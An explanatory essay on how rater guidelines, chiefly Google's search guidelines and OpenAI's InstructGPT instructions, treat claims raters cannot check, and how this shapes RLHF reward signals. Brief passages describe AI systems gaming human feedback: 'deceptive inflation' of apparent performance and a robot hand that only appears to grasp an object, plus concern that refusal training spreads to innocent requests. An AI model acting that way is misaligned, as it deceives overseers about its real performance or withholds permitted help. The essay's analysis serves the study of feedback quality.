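# How annotation guidelines tell human raters to handle claims they cannot check

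## What raters are asked to judge, and when they cannot check it

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that companies and research groups give to raters, the people who judge web pages, search results and AI answers. Raters may also be called labelers, annotators, evaluators or crowdworkers. Their judgments help engineers choose between two versions of a search engine, measure how good an AI model is, and train the next model.

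Much of what raters read contains factual claims, and sometimes a rater cannot confirm or refute a claim with the knowledge, tools and time available. The claim is then uncheckable for that rater, even if a specialist with more time could settle it. The rater usually still has to enter a rating. The guideline's instructions for such cases, if there are any, affect whether the resulting data favour accurate answers or answers that merely seem reasonable to someone who has not checked them.

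### Who rates, and what they rate

Large technology companies hire many of their raters through outside vendors. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA (a union of Alphabet workers) and TechEquity (an advocacy organisation) surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and reported a median wage of 15 dollars an hour. The groups recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample may lean towards people with a grievance.

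The number of people involved varies widely. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with the help of about 40 contractors, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 50,000 include people who were trying to provoke bad behaviour as well as people comparing answers.

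The simplest rating task is to score one answer. OpenAI's contractors gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7. In a preference comparison, the rater says which of two or more answers is better. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus, described the search-engine equivalent to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, in which Google runs one query through two versions of its algorithm and Gill ranks the results side by side.

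Labelling single claims is slower and more exact. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators worked with answers already split into separate claims. They read the question and the whole answer, then looked through up to ten pieces of possible evidence in a fixed order, stopping once they could decide. For each claim, they recorded labels for its factuality and importance, the link they had relied on, and the passage they took from it.

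Labels of this sort are mostly used to test automatic fact-checkers and AI models, while comparisons are used more directly in training. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on refining language models, that developers commonly train on rankings and keep scores as supplementary data. Lambert also points out that the "chosen" answer in a comparison is often not correct. It only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, and all the answers may be wrong.

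### Why a claim resists checking

Raters fail to check claims for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The obvious one is a lack of expertise. A rater may not understand a claim about drug interactions well enough to know what evidence would bear on it. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, only 13% of respondents said they never received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. It is less clear how much expertise changes the final verdict. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), annotators with varying levels of expertise searched for evidence on medical claims. Those who knew the field chose their evidence more carefully, but their verdicts did not differ very much from the others'. The researchers wanted further study before giving this result much weight.

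Other raters would know how to check a claim but don't have time. Of the surveyed workers, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those thought it was often too short for accurate work. The people who labelled claims by hand for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual research benchmark of false claims by AI models, also worked fast. They labelled roughly 350 claims an hour, or about one every ten seconds, which leaves little time to look anything up.

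Some tasks don't let raters search for evidence. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators saw up to ten web search results for each claim and, for biographies, up to ten passages from Wikipedia. They had to judge the claim from this evidence, without searching further or drawing on what they already knew. This makes sense for auditing an automatic checker, but it means that an annotator can know a claim is true and still be unable to mark it as supported.

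For other claims, a search finds no good evidence. *The Case for Claim Difficulty Assessment in Automatic Fact Checking* (2021) describes a claim about South Africa for which the best two results were a blog and comments in the transcript of a news show, and the transcript was about US law. Sometimes the evidence is scattered across sources. For a claim about Wisconsin families and a Republican tax break on estates, no single source discussed both, so a checker would have had to combine several. Claims about private life are even harder to check, since there may be no public record.

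Raters could not check some claims even with more time, because no fact would settle them. The guidelines for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web, give the example "Ohio is the best state". The sentence is readable, but nobody can say what "best" refers to. The designers made a label for such cases, *Claim Too Vague*, and offered it only in the last quality check, after earlier annotators had disagreed about the verdict.

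### What a guideline can tell the rater to do

A guideline writer who foresees an uncheckable claim has a limited stock of instructions to choose from.

- Research the claim. The rater looks it up, perhaps by opening the pages that an answer cites. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) mentions that human judges may do this on the web or inside the rating interface itself.
- Skip the item. A skip rule says when a rater may decline. The annotators for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* passed over any claim that arrived without candidate evidence.
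- Judge the source, by asking whether the website or author is one that people have reason to trust on the subject.
- Judge only the supplied evidence. The question becomes one of support, meaning whether the evidence backs the claim, and truth drops out of it.
- Declare a tie, if the scale has one. Lambert gives an example of a five-point comparison scale with a tie in the middle. On the eight-point scale in some early work there was no middle, so a rater with no view had to lean one way.
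- Mark "cannot tell". In the guidelines for *FEVEROUS* (2021), a fact-checking dataset, annotators who find no evidence must still submit a verdict, and the verdict is *Not enough Information*.
- Penalize the claim, by treating whatever the rater could not verify as a fault in the answer.
- Use best judgment. A guideline that is silent on the matter amounts to the same instruction.

Raters can give the same sentence opposite labels depending on whether they are told to check it against the cited sources or to research it themselves. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, was unusually blunt in telling annotators to judge only whether the cited excerpts supported a claim, not whether it was correct in general. Annotators had to answer No for a true claim that the excerpts did not support, and Yes for a supported claim even if they suspected the source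 was wrong. If they had been told to research the claims instead, both answers could have been reversed.

Researchers may also change a rater's label before using it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* let annotators choose *Cannot tell from evidence*, but counted that label as unsupported in its analysis because the automatic checkers it was auditing did the same. *MUCH* dropped its neutral label after finding that it caused most of the disagreements between annotators, and kept only factual and non-factual. It also told annotators to count a refusal to answer as correct, because a refusal invents nothing. Few raters in a preference comparison would treat a refusal that favorably without being told to.

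### How a comparison becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score, to predict which answers raters would prefer. They then train the AI model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt and broke every ranking into pairs: six pairs for four answers, 36 for nine. Take one pair, with prompt x, preferred answer w and rejected answer l, and write r for the reward model's score. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

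loss = −log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so σ of the gap between two scores can serve as the probability that the first answer beats the second. Training averages this loss over all the pairs. If raters prefer answer A to answer B a share p of the time, the average loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals p. The reward gap is then log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds that a rater prefers A to B, which is zero when raters are evenly split.

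The formula does not account for why people preferred an answer, so a vote from someone who spent ten minutes looking up a date counts as much as a vote from someone who liked the tone.

Suppose a rater compares a confident wrong answer with a hedged correct one. The rater spots the error with probability d and then always picks the correct answer. A rater who misses the error picks the confident answer with probability c, so the wrong answer wins with probability (1 − d)c. With illustrative values of d = 0.2 and c = 0.75, the wrong answer wins 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the comparisons, and its reward advantage is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

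The correct answer wins on average only if (1 − d)c is below one half. With c = 0.75, raters must spot the error more than a third of the time. If raters had no preference for confident answers (c = 0.5), any detection rate above zero would be enough.

Hiring more raters of the same kind does not help. If five of them vote independently and the majority decides, the wrong answer wins about 68% of the time, up from 60% with a single rater, because voting amplifies whatever tendency the raters share. A skip rule could help a good deal. If everyone who missed the error realised that they had not checked and skipped, only the raters who caught it would vote, and the correct answer would win every remaining comparison. But the developer would also lose 80% of the data, which is one reason to expect people who buy ratings to dislike skip rules.

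The problem is not limited to confident wording. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a similar numerical example. Evaluators always recognise that one action is worth 1. A second action is worth 10, but they recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it as worthless. They therefore prefer the first action in most comparisons, although their own estimates of the second average higher. The same survey describes an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object while watching a flat image of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen this looked the same as reaching for it.

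*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what they are judging. If developers assume these raters see everything, RLHF can produce "deceptive inflation", where the model makes its performance look better than it is. The proofs assume an idealised rater who works out the expected value of what is hidden, which the paper concedes is unrealistic for actual people. The paper also gives a first demonstration that modelling what raters cannot see improves the outcome.

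### Human ratings beside AI graders and rubrics

Human raters now share the work of judging answers with AI models, which sometimes grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) says that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone and makes much use of synthetic data generated from written specifications, but that human feedback still plays "a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also says that most model providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. In a clause of its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic lists preference selection first among the ways hired workers improve its models. Lambert considers the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown.

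The human part of the job is changing, though. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where no automatic test can verify an answer. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on people who train AI for a living, companies have spent billions of dollars having professionals write down what counts as good work in their fields. The report says they did this because chatbots trained on graded answers had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be much use. Scale AI, which sells this kind of data, describes the change as a promotion for the human, from labelling preferences to designing the criteria.

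AI graders often still depend on human judgment, because developers train them on it. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes a rubric and another scores answers against it, and both are rewarded when the scores reproduce the order in which people ranked the answers. If those people missed an error, the grader is rewarded for missing it too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found that AI judges' preferences differ substantially from human ones, and that in some cases they respond to superficial features such as an answer's length or the year of a cited work. It suggests letting the AI judge open the cited documents, as a human rater with enough time could.

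## Google's search guidelines: judging the source when the claim is hard to judge

Search engines had human raters before chatbots did, and Google's raters work from its 182-page *General Guidelines* (2025). Google once kept the document confidential, but copies kept leaking and it decided to publish an official version, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Roughly 16,000 raters use the guidelines, according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a blog post on search marketing. In April 2026, the post still listed the September 11, 2025 edition as current.

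A search rater may go from a page about meningitis to one about tax forms to one about a part for a 2002 Volvo, and nobody knows enough to check the claims on all of them. The guidelines deal with this mostly by having raters answer easier questions. A rater who can't tell whether a claim is true can often still find out who is making it, what other people think of them, and whether experts in the field agree.

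### Two scores, and what they affect

Raters give two main scores. Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its purpose, regardless of the search that led to it. The rater explores the page and the website around it, then sets a slider at Lowest, Low, Medium, High or Highest, or halfway between two of these. Needs Met measures how well a result satisfies somebody who typed a particular query, and its ratings are Fails to Meet, Slightly Meets, Moderately Meets, Highly Meets and Fully Meets. Subaru's homepage might be an excellent page, but it rates Fails to Meet for the query "german cars" because Subaru is Japanese.

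Google tells raters that no single rating can directly move a page up or down in the results. It uses ratings to measure how well search is working and to improve search "by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results". When it revised the guidelines two years earlier, Google (2023) said that ratings "don't directly influence ranking". On its company blog, Google says a typical use of ratings is to compare a proposed improvement side by side with the current search engine, the kind of test Kirn Gill II described.

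Ratings can still affect search results indirectly. If raters consistently mark down pages by unknown authors, a change to the algorithm that demotes such pages will look like an improvement when engineers test it. A habit that all the raters share, perhaps learned from the guidelines, can therefore affect what everybody sees, while one rater's mistake about one page has almost no effect.

### How much accuracy a topic demands

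A rater starts a Page Quality task by asking whether the page has a harmful purpose or deceives people about its purpose, and whether it could harm people in one of the ways the guidelines describe. If either answer is yes, the rater gives the page the Lowest rating. Otherwise, the rater judges how well the page achieves its purpose.

The rater also has to decide whether the topic is what Google calls "Your Money or Your Life", or YMYL. These topics could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society, including elections and trust in public institutions. Topics fall on a spectrum. Tsunami evacuation routes are clearly YMYL, a weather forecast or advice on how often to replace a toothbrush might be, and a list of music award winners almost certainly isn't. In hard cases, the rater asks whether a careful person would go to experts to avoid harm,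 or whether most people would be content to ask their friends.

In 2022, Google refocused its definition of YMYL on topics that need a high level of accuracy to prevent significant harm, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022). Google changed the definitions again in September 2025, in an update it called minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

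Sorting topics this way helps raters decide which claims to check first when time is short. Google considers a wrong height for a celebrity too trivial to make a page harmfully misleading, while a false election date can earn a page the Lowest rating. Harmless errors still count against a page, so a list of the world's tallest mountains that omits Everest is rated Low.

### Checking the claim itself

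Raters consider whether the content of any informational page is factually accurate. On YMYL pages, they also consider whether it agrees with "well-established expert consensus". This lets them judge claims they can't check themselves. For example, a rater with no medical training can't weigh the trials of a cancer drug, but can look up what professional societies recommend. Google describes consensus as what authorities in the relevant field widely agree on, but mostly leaves raters to work out who those authorities are and how wide the agreement has to be.

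The fullest instructions on doubtful claims are in section 4.4, "Harmfully Misleading Information". Any page that contains such information gets the Lowest rating, whether or not the writer meant to deceive. The section covers three kinds of harmful claims. Some contradict straightforward, widely accepted facts (a report that a living world leader has died). Some contradict expert consensus (lemons cure cancer). Others are unsubstantiated, meaning that no reasonable facts or evidence support them (the US government planned the September 11 attacks, or world leaders are lizard people).

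Some of these claims are harder to check than others. A rater can check an election date with one search. The claim about lemons and cancer takes a little longer, because the rater has to find out what cancer specialists think, but it is so well known that the answer will be online. An unsubstantiated claim may have no published refutation. Google concedes that fact-checking websites can't keep up with the volume of theories, and that some theories include an assertion that the debunkers are wrong. It therefore tells raters to treat a claim as unsubstantiated if it "seems wildly improbable" and independent, trustworthy sources can't verify it.

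Both halves of that rule have to hold, so it doesn't cover a claim that no source confirms but that sounds perfectly reasonable. The rater's own sense of what is likely can therefore decide the matter. The rule is written this way with good reason, because the web is full of true statements that nobody else has confirmed, and a rater who marked them all as misinformation would often be wrong. But the rule also lets through any false claim that sounds sensible, so while it easily catches claims about lizard people, it probably misses a made-up recovery time for a minor operation.

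Section 4.4 also lists material that raters should not treat as harmfully misleading. This includes satire, astrology and folklore that make no hard claims to accuracy, reviews that express a preference, and questions with no established answer, such as which healthcare system works better.

Google tells raters twice in the section to research claims "to the extent the task time allows". Neither instruction gives a number of minutes, so in practice the task or the rater's employer sets the limit, and many of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey found theirs too short. Raters can hand back a task if they still don't understand the query after researching it, or if a browser warning makes them unwilling to open the page. Section 4.4 includes no such option for a claim they couldn't check.

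Google's guidelines instead give a general rule for doubt. They tell raters not to struggle over a Page Quality score but to give their best rating and move on. Raters who can't decide between two ratings should use the lower one, and those torn between three should use the middle one. For a claim that a rater can't check, this amounts to using best judgment and leaning slightly toward a lower rating.

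### Reputation and trust

How much a rater researches a claim depends on the time available, but Google requires raters to research the source's reputation in every Page Quality task. A rushed rater who follows the guidelines exactly will therefore skip the fact-check but still research the source.

To research IBM's reputation, the rater searches for the company's name while excluding ibm.com, so that the results come from other sources. News articles, Wikipedia, customer reviews and awards can all serve as evidence, but figures for a site's traffic can't. If a website and reputable independent sources disagree about the website, the rater believes the independent sources. On YMYL topics, the rater goes by the opinions of experts in the field. Reputation also depends on the subject, so a site famous for its funny videos may deserve no trust on finance.

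In two of Google's examples, raters judge a website by its reputation. The first is a shop selling children's jungle gyms. The site looks fine, but reviews elsewhere describe customers who sent money and received nothing, and a news article reports financial fraud, so every page on the site gets the Lowest rating. In the second, the rater reads on Wikipedia that the Cleveland Clinic is one of the top four hospitals in the United States and finds news articles that confirm it. Google concludes that users can trust the medical information on the clinic's website. The first inference is stronger because reports of fraud bear directly on whether the shop will deliver. A hospital's ranking is decent evidence that somebody competent wrote a given paragraph on its website, but only indirect evidence that the paragraph is right.

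Raters use all this to assess experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, or E-E-A-T. Experience is first-hand familiarity with the subject, such as having used the product under review. Expertise is knowledge or skill. An authoritative source is the one people go to for a subject, such as the official government page for renewing a passport. Trust is the extent to which a page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable, and it matters most. Google gives the example of a financial scam, which is untrustworthy even if the person running it is highly expert at scams.

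Accuracy is thus part of what trust means, while the other three qualities are evidence that a page can be trusted. The rater collects this evidence from what the author claims about themselves, what outsiders say, and what the page shows. A video of someone styling hair can show their skill without any diploma, but written medical advice rarely shows its author's skill to a reader who isn't a doctor.

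The source also has to suit the claim. Someone who has been pregnant can usefully explain how to arrange pillows in the last trimester, but advice on which sleep medications are safe should come from experts. The distinction is sometimes hard to see. Google says information on life expectancy under different liver cancer treatments should come from experts. Yet it gives the top rating to a question-and-answer page about how long most cancer patients live, where people without medical expertise describe how long a relative survived. Google justifies the rating by saying that the page offers experience, not medical advice, but a rater would have no practical way to check those stories.

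### A doubtful claim on a small website

A rater who isn't a dentist might have to rate an article on a small dental health website about dry socket, a painful condition that can follow the removal of a tooth. The article includes the claim that a certain home-made rinse halves the healing time.

The page seems meant to inform people and isn't selling the rinse, so it has no obvious deceptive purpose. The topic is clearly YMYL, since bad advice could change how someone seeks treatment. The rater looks up the rinse, and if dental associations warned that it was dangerous, the page would get Lowest. Suppose instead that they don't mention it and no reliable source confirms or denies the claim. The claim contradicts no consensus and isn't wildly improbable, so section 4.4 doesn't apply.

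Next the rater searches for the website's reputation and finds nothing. Google tells raters that for a small website this is "not indicative of high or low quality", because many small businesses and community organisations rely on word of mouth. It also tells them to pay extra attention to everything else, especially on a YMYL topic. The rating now depends mainly on what the rater can find out about the author.

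| What the rater finds | Closest case or rule in the guidelines | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| No author, owner or contact details | A medical page on dry socket with no information about who is responsible | Lowest |
| A named author with no sign of medical training | An article on how long flu lasts, by an author with no evident medical expertise | Low |
| An author whose expertise seems overstated | The rule on exaggerated or mildly misleading information about the author | Low |
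| An author who falsely claims to be a dentist | The rule on deceptive information about expertise | Lowest |
| A dentist whose credentials the rater can confirm | The general standards for adequate or high E-E-A-T | Medium or higher |

The sentence about the rinse is the same in every row, and the rater never learns whether the rinse works. Google's explanations for its own dry socket and flu examples are about who wrote the text, and don't mention any error in it either.

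As the guidelines say, the lack of a reputation does not by itself count against the site. But an expert recommendation could have shown that the author knew the subject, and without one the rater has to rely on the author's credentials. A page by an experienced amateur will therefore be rated Low, even if its advice about the rinse is correct.

### Answers shown on the results page

The Needs Met score comes closer to rating the claim itself. Before raters give Fully Meets to a result that states a specific fact, Google requires them to check that the fact is accurate and that expert consensus, where it exists, supports it. Informational results must also be accurate to earn Highly Meets, and medical and scientific pages with that rating must represent the consensus unless the user is clearly looking for an alternative view. A result with incorrect information may be rated Fails to Meet.

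The same error can therefore matter a lot for one score and very little for the other. The guidelines give a celebrity's height as an example of a trivial detail when raters are looking for misleading pages. But for the search "how tall was julia child", a result must give the correct height to earn Fully Meets.

Most of the wrong answers used as examples are easy to check. For Air Canada's phone number, the rater goes to the airline's own website, selects the United States and compares the numbers. Another result says a man named Werner Bösendörfer invented stairs, which almost any rater would know is false without looking it up. When a fact is hard to check, the main guidance is to be conservative with the Fully Meets rating and to choose a lower one when in doubt.

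In one example, Google penalizes an answer for its uncertainty. Someone searches for the length of the film *Oppenheimer*, and the result is a page that quotes one of its actors: "I think it's almost three hours." The film runs for three hours, so the actor was nearly right. Google rates the result Fails to Meet because the context doesn't give the user confidence that the answer is correct. That is fair for a running time, since a cinema listing would settle it and an actor's recollection is a poor source. The same standard would work badly for questions whose answer really is uncertain. A page that gives Novak Djokovic's fastest serve only as "over 200 km/h" gets a higher rating, Slightly Meets, although the user wanted a specific number.

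Google uses the term Special Content Result Blocks for results that answer the query on the results page itself, so that many users never click. Weather panels are one example. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows with its search results, also fit the description, and Search Engine Land reported that the September 2025 edition of the guidelines added examples of them.

If most users would not click, raters judge such a block by its content alone. When the task also asks for a Page Quality rating, that rating always applies to the landing page behind the block. Raters therefore assess reputation and E-E-A-T for the pages that a summary links to, but judge the summary itself by its accuracy and helpfulness. One version of the task, called Block Content Needs Met, forbids raters to click through to the landing pages, though they could still look a claim up elsewhere.

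In some of these examples, Google gives more attention to completeness than to accuracy. It rates a result about the price of a camel Moderately Meets because the "overview" doesn't fully address what a user in Las Vegas might want to know. A comparison of non-dairy options at two ice cream shops fails because it names only one sorbet at one shop. Google doesn't mention in either explanation whether the price or the sorbet is right.

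Raters don't check fast-changing information, such as stock prices or forecasts. It may have gone out of date between when the task was created and when it is rated, so raters assume that the block shows current information unless told otherwise. This is sensible when the screenshot is old, but it means the ratings don't measure whether the block is up to date for real users.

### Where the source is good evidence

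Google anticipates that new raters might ask whether they are just giving high ratings to pages that "look" good, and answers that the goal is "the exact opposite". Reputation research requires raters to look outside the page for evidence other than its prose. For raters who can't detect an error, this is better than trusting the more confident writer.

A small calculation shows how large the gain could be. Suppose that claims on established medical websites are right 95% of the time and claims on anonymous ones 70% of the time. These numbers are invented. A rater compares one claim of each kind, can't check either, and always sides with the established site. In the cases where exactly one of the two claims is right, the rater picks the right one with probability

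(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 0.89

assuming that the two sites make their errors independently. That is a good score for someone who has checked nothing. The method works best where the facts have been settled for some time, as with most everyday medical advice, or where an official body decides them, as with passport rules and tax forms. It also works well against fraud, because cheated customers leave reviews.

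In this calculation, the rater sides with the established site every time, including on the 5% of its claims that are wrong, and doesn't learn which claims those are.

### Where it fails

Consensus is a poor guide to new findings. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren contradicted that consensus by linking ulcers to a bacterium, and they were right. A rater applying today's guidelines would have had to mark their claim down, and could have rated it Lowest if it seemed likely to put patients off their treatment. Google requires high-quality pages to agree with expert consensus only "when such consensus exists", which protects claims on open questions but not correct challenges to an established view. The policy is still defensible, because raters are far more likely to meet a false claim like the lemon cure than a correct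 challenge like Marshall and Warren's, and they cannot tell the two apart.

Raters have a similar problem with news. The guidelines highly praise original reporting, meaning information that nobody would have known without the article. A rater can hardly confirm such a story on the first day, when there may be no independent sources. The rater can still consider the newspaper's record, its awards, and whether the article describes its primary sources.

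The only source for a local fact is often the business or organisation itself. Google accepts this for simple matters and calls a fish and chip restaurant the go-to source for information about itself. The restaurant knows its own opening hours best. But if it claims to serve the best chips in the county, it has a conflict of interest, and there may be no independent review to consult.

Google's Page Quality instructions warn that harmful pages can be "seemingly 'official', 'expert', or 'authoritative'", and that some mimic scientific papers or encyclopedia entries. Google tells raters to evaluate every page for harm, including those of governments, universities and charities, and Section 4.4 repeats that harmfully misleading information gets the Lowest rating regardless of the source. The warning is right, but a rater can follow it only by noticing that the claim is false, and raters rely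 on the source when they can't judge the claim themselves. In those cases, a respectable source will probably still protect a bad page.

Reputation research is also partly circular, because raters look for evidence about a source using Google, the system their ratings are supposed to test. Several of the guidelines' examples rely on Wikipedia to establish that a site is reputable, yet Google cautions elsewhere that no single author or organisation vouches for the accuracy of Wikipedia's articles, and that their quality varies.

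Wikipedia articles have no known author, so raters judge encyclopedias of this kind by the website's reputation. They should give a High or Highest rating only if the site has a very good record for accuracy and the article cites appropriate references. A forum post can rate well even if its writer is identified only by a username, because the post itself and other users' comments may show whether the writer knows the subject.

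Machine-written text is harder to judge. Google doesn't penalize generative AI as such, and asks raters to look for effort, originality and value. Its examples of bad automatic text tend to be easy to spot. An article about the praying mantis switches to "praying mollies" and says there are no poisonous snakes. A page about chickens in cold weather contains sentences that make sense individually but not together. Google also repeatedly cites poor writing when explaining Low and Lowest ratings, for pages about stomach flu, pimples, nuclear power and holiday "toxins".

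Such clues help raters spot careless text, but current AI models usually make their errors in clean prose. A dishonest site owner can also add an invented author with a generated photograph, which the guidelines list as grounds for a Lowest rating if the rater spots it. One parenting website's terms of use said that AI might have partly written some articles and that they were not for the general public. A rater who hadn't read those terms could have rated an article on giving babies whole milk quite differently.

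Judging the source helps least when both candidates have the same author. A rater who compares two answers from one chatbot, as Google's own chatbot contractors may do under separate instructions, finds the same company and reputation behind both. In the calculation above, the two reliability figures would then be equal, and the rater's chance of picking the right answer would fall from 89% to 50%.

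## OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions: truthfulness without a checking procedure

Raters who compare two answers from the same chatbot can't use the source's reputation to choose between them, so their instructions have to address the answers themselves. OpenAI wrote an early set of such instructions in 2022 for the contractors who rated InstructGPT, its fine-tuned versions of the language model GPT-3. OpenAI no longer uses them, but others have reused them. Hugging Face based part of its own rating instructions on them, and Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for AI training, defines accuracy in almost the same words in a sample document called *Example RLHF guidelines*.

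The InstructGPT paper prints only about a page of the instructions that raters received. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the full instructions are very long. On the project's GitHub page, OpenAI links to a separate document with the instructions for the final evaluations, which may cover cases that the printed page leaves out.

### What counts as truthful

The printed instructions tell raters to make sure answers are helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task, for example by using clear language and not rambling. A truthful answer "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". A harmless answer doesn't hurt people, property, the environment or important institutions.

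OpenAI gives three examples of truthful behaviour:

- In tasks like summarization, the answer uses only information from the text supplied and doesn't make up details.
- The answer contains no clearly false information about the world, such as a statement that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison.
- The answer avoids misleading information and "information with questionable authenticity". If a user asks why Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise. It shouldn't say "It's not totally clear".

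A rater can check a summary against the text on the screen, and can settle the claim about Clinton from memory or with one search. But the word "clearly" means the instruction covers falsehoods that raters recognise, and many false claims look like true ones to a reader who doesn't know the subject.

Only the phrase "questionable authenticity" could cover a claim that the rater can't check, and it is hard to apply. If it means any unconfirmed claim, raters should mark down most detailed answers on unfamiliar subjects, including correct ones, but if it means only claims that look suspicious, they will miss well-written inventions. The example doesn't help raters choose between these readings, since it is easy to find out that Clinton never went to jail. The hedged reply is also marked down in the example, which is right because there is nothing to be unsure about, but a rater might then mark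 down hedging on questions where the evidence is unclear.

The printed page doesn't mention searching the web, how long to spend on a claim, or what to do when a search finds nothing. Google's search guidelines at least tell raters to research claims as far as the task time allows.

### When helpfulness wins

OpenAI tells raters that, for most tasks, being truthful and harmless matters more than being helpful. But raters should prefer an answer that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is in a high-stakes domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

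When two answers are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters decide which is more likely to harm the person who will use it and rank that one lower. If the task doesn't make this clear, they mark a tie. In borderline cases, they should ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The page ends with an instruction to use their best judgment.

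This rule works well for raters who know the facts. Suppose a user asks for ten films to watch. One answer lists ten good films but gets a release date wrong by a year, while the other has no mistakes but lists only three films. The rater would prefer the longer list because it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and the wrong date will harm nobody.

Suppose a user asks how long a beech hedge takes to reach two metres. One answer gives five years and adds a planting schedule with spacing and feeding dates. The other gives a common range of four to ten years, depending on the soil and pruning. The rater has never planted a hedge and has no time to research the question.

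The general rule is to prefer the more truthful answer, but the rater doesn't know which one that is. The schedule is much more helpful if it is right, and gardening isn't a high-stakes domain, but to apply the exception the rater would also have to know that the schedule is only *slightly* less truthful. An error the rater can't see might be trivial or might ruin the hedge. The question about harm, and the permission to mark a tie that comes with it, are for answers that are about equally helpful, and these aren't. The remaining question is which customer assistant the rater would rather have, and most people would probably choose the one who gives them a plan.

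If the user had asked how long to wait between doses of two medicines, the exception wouldn't apply, because medical advice is high-stakes. The rater would return to the general rule and still not know which answer was more truthful. But harm would be easier to judge. OpenAI counts bad real-world advice as a harm, and a rater with no medical training can see that an answer naming a short interval would do more damage if it were wrong than one telling the user to ask a pharmacist, even without knowing whether the interval is wrong.

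This gives the rater a reason to choose, but it favours cautious answers whether or not they are correct. Earlier in the project, OpenAI had raters label answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because the label "required too much speculation" about how people would use the answers. Raters in the final evaluations still had to guess which of two answers was more likely to harm the user.

### One order for training, another for evaluation

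The page of instructions printed in the InstructGPT paper comes from the final evaluations, in which OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. When raters were labelling the data used to train the reward model, OpenAI had them put helpfulness first.

The difference may be smaller than it sounds for errors that raters notice, because an answer the rater knows to be false usually isn't very helpful either. It matters more when the rater can't tell what is true. A rater who puts helpfulness first can choose the planting schedule because it looks more useful, without having to ask whether it is only slightly less truthful.

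OpenAI says it was exploring ways to have models sometimes put truthfulness and harmlessness first during training, particularly by refusing some requests. It saw two difficulties. Applications carry different levels of risk, so developers would probably want to configure what a model refuses, and a model trained to refuse might start refusing innocent requests. These are reasonable worries about refusals but weaker reasons for putting helpfulness above factual accuracy, since a model can say it is unsure of a date and still answer the question.

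During the project, OpenAI also rewrote confusing or inconsistent passages in the instructions, changed the labels it collected and gave raters feedback. The training comparisons therefore probably reflect several versions of the instructions.

In its sample, Mercor tells contractors to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". OpenAI also put helpfulness first in training. Mercor adds to the definition of accuracy a requirement that the answer include all relevant information. This probably favours longer answers, because a rater who can't check whether the details are right can still see how many there are.

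### Ties that left no trace

When OpenAI's raters ranked the answers to a prompt, the interface encouraged ties between answers that seemed similar in quality, so raters didn't have to invent a preference when they couldn't choose between two answers. But OpenAI dropped the ties when it trained the reward model.

As an invented example, suppose raters compare 100 pairs like the two answers about the hedge. They prefer the confident answer in 36, prefer the cautious one in 24, and mark 40 as ties. With the ties removed, the confident answer wins 60% of comparisons, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.41. If OpenAI had counted each tie as half a win for each side, the confident answer would have won 56%, for an advantage of log(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24. When ties are dropped, raters who admit they can't decide do nothing to reduce the influence of those who decide on style.

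OpenAI had an understandable reason to drop ties. The loss it used to train the reward model requires one answer to rank above the other. A tie could mean, for example, that two poems were equally good or that the rater didn't know which of two dates was right. If OpenAI had trained the reward model to score all tied answers equally, the model would have learned to treat unchecked answers as equally good, which may also be wrong.

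A separate "cannot tell" label would have distinguished these cases. The paper lists twelve things that raters recorded about each answer, including its overall quality and whether it contained made-up facts, an opinion or harmful advice. The list has no item for claims the rater couldn't verify.

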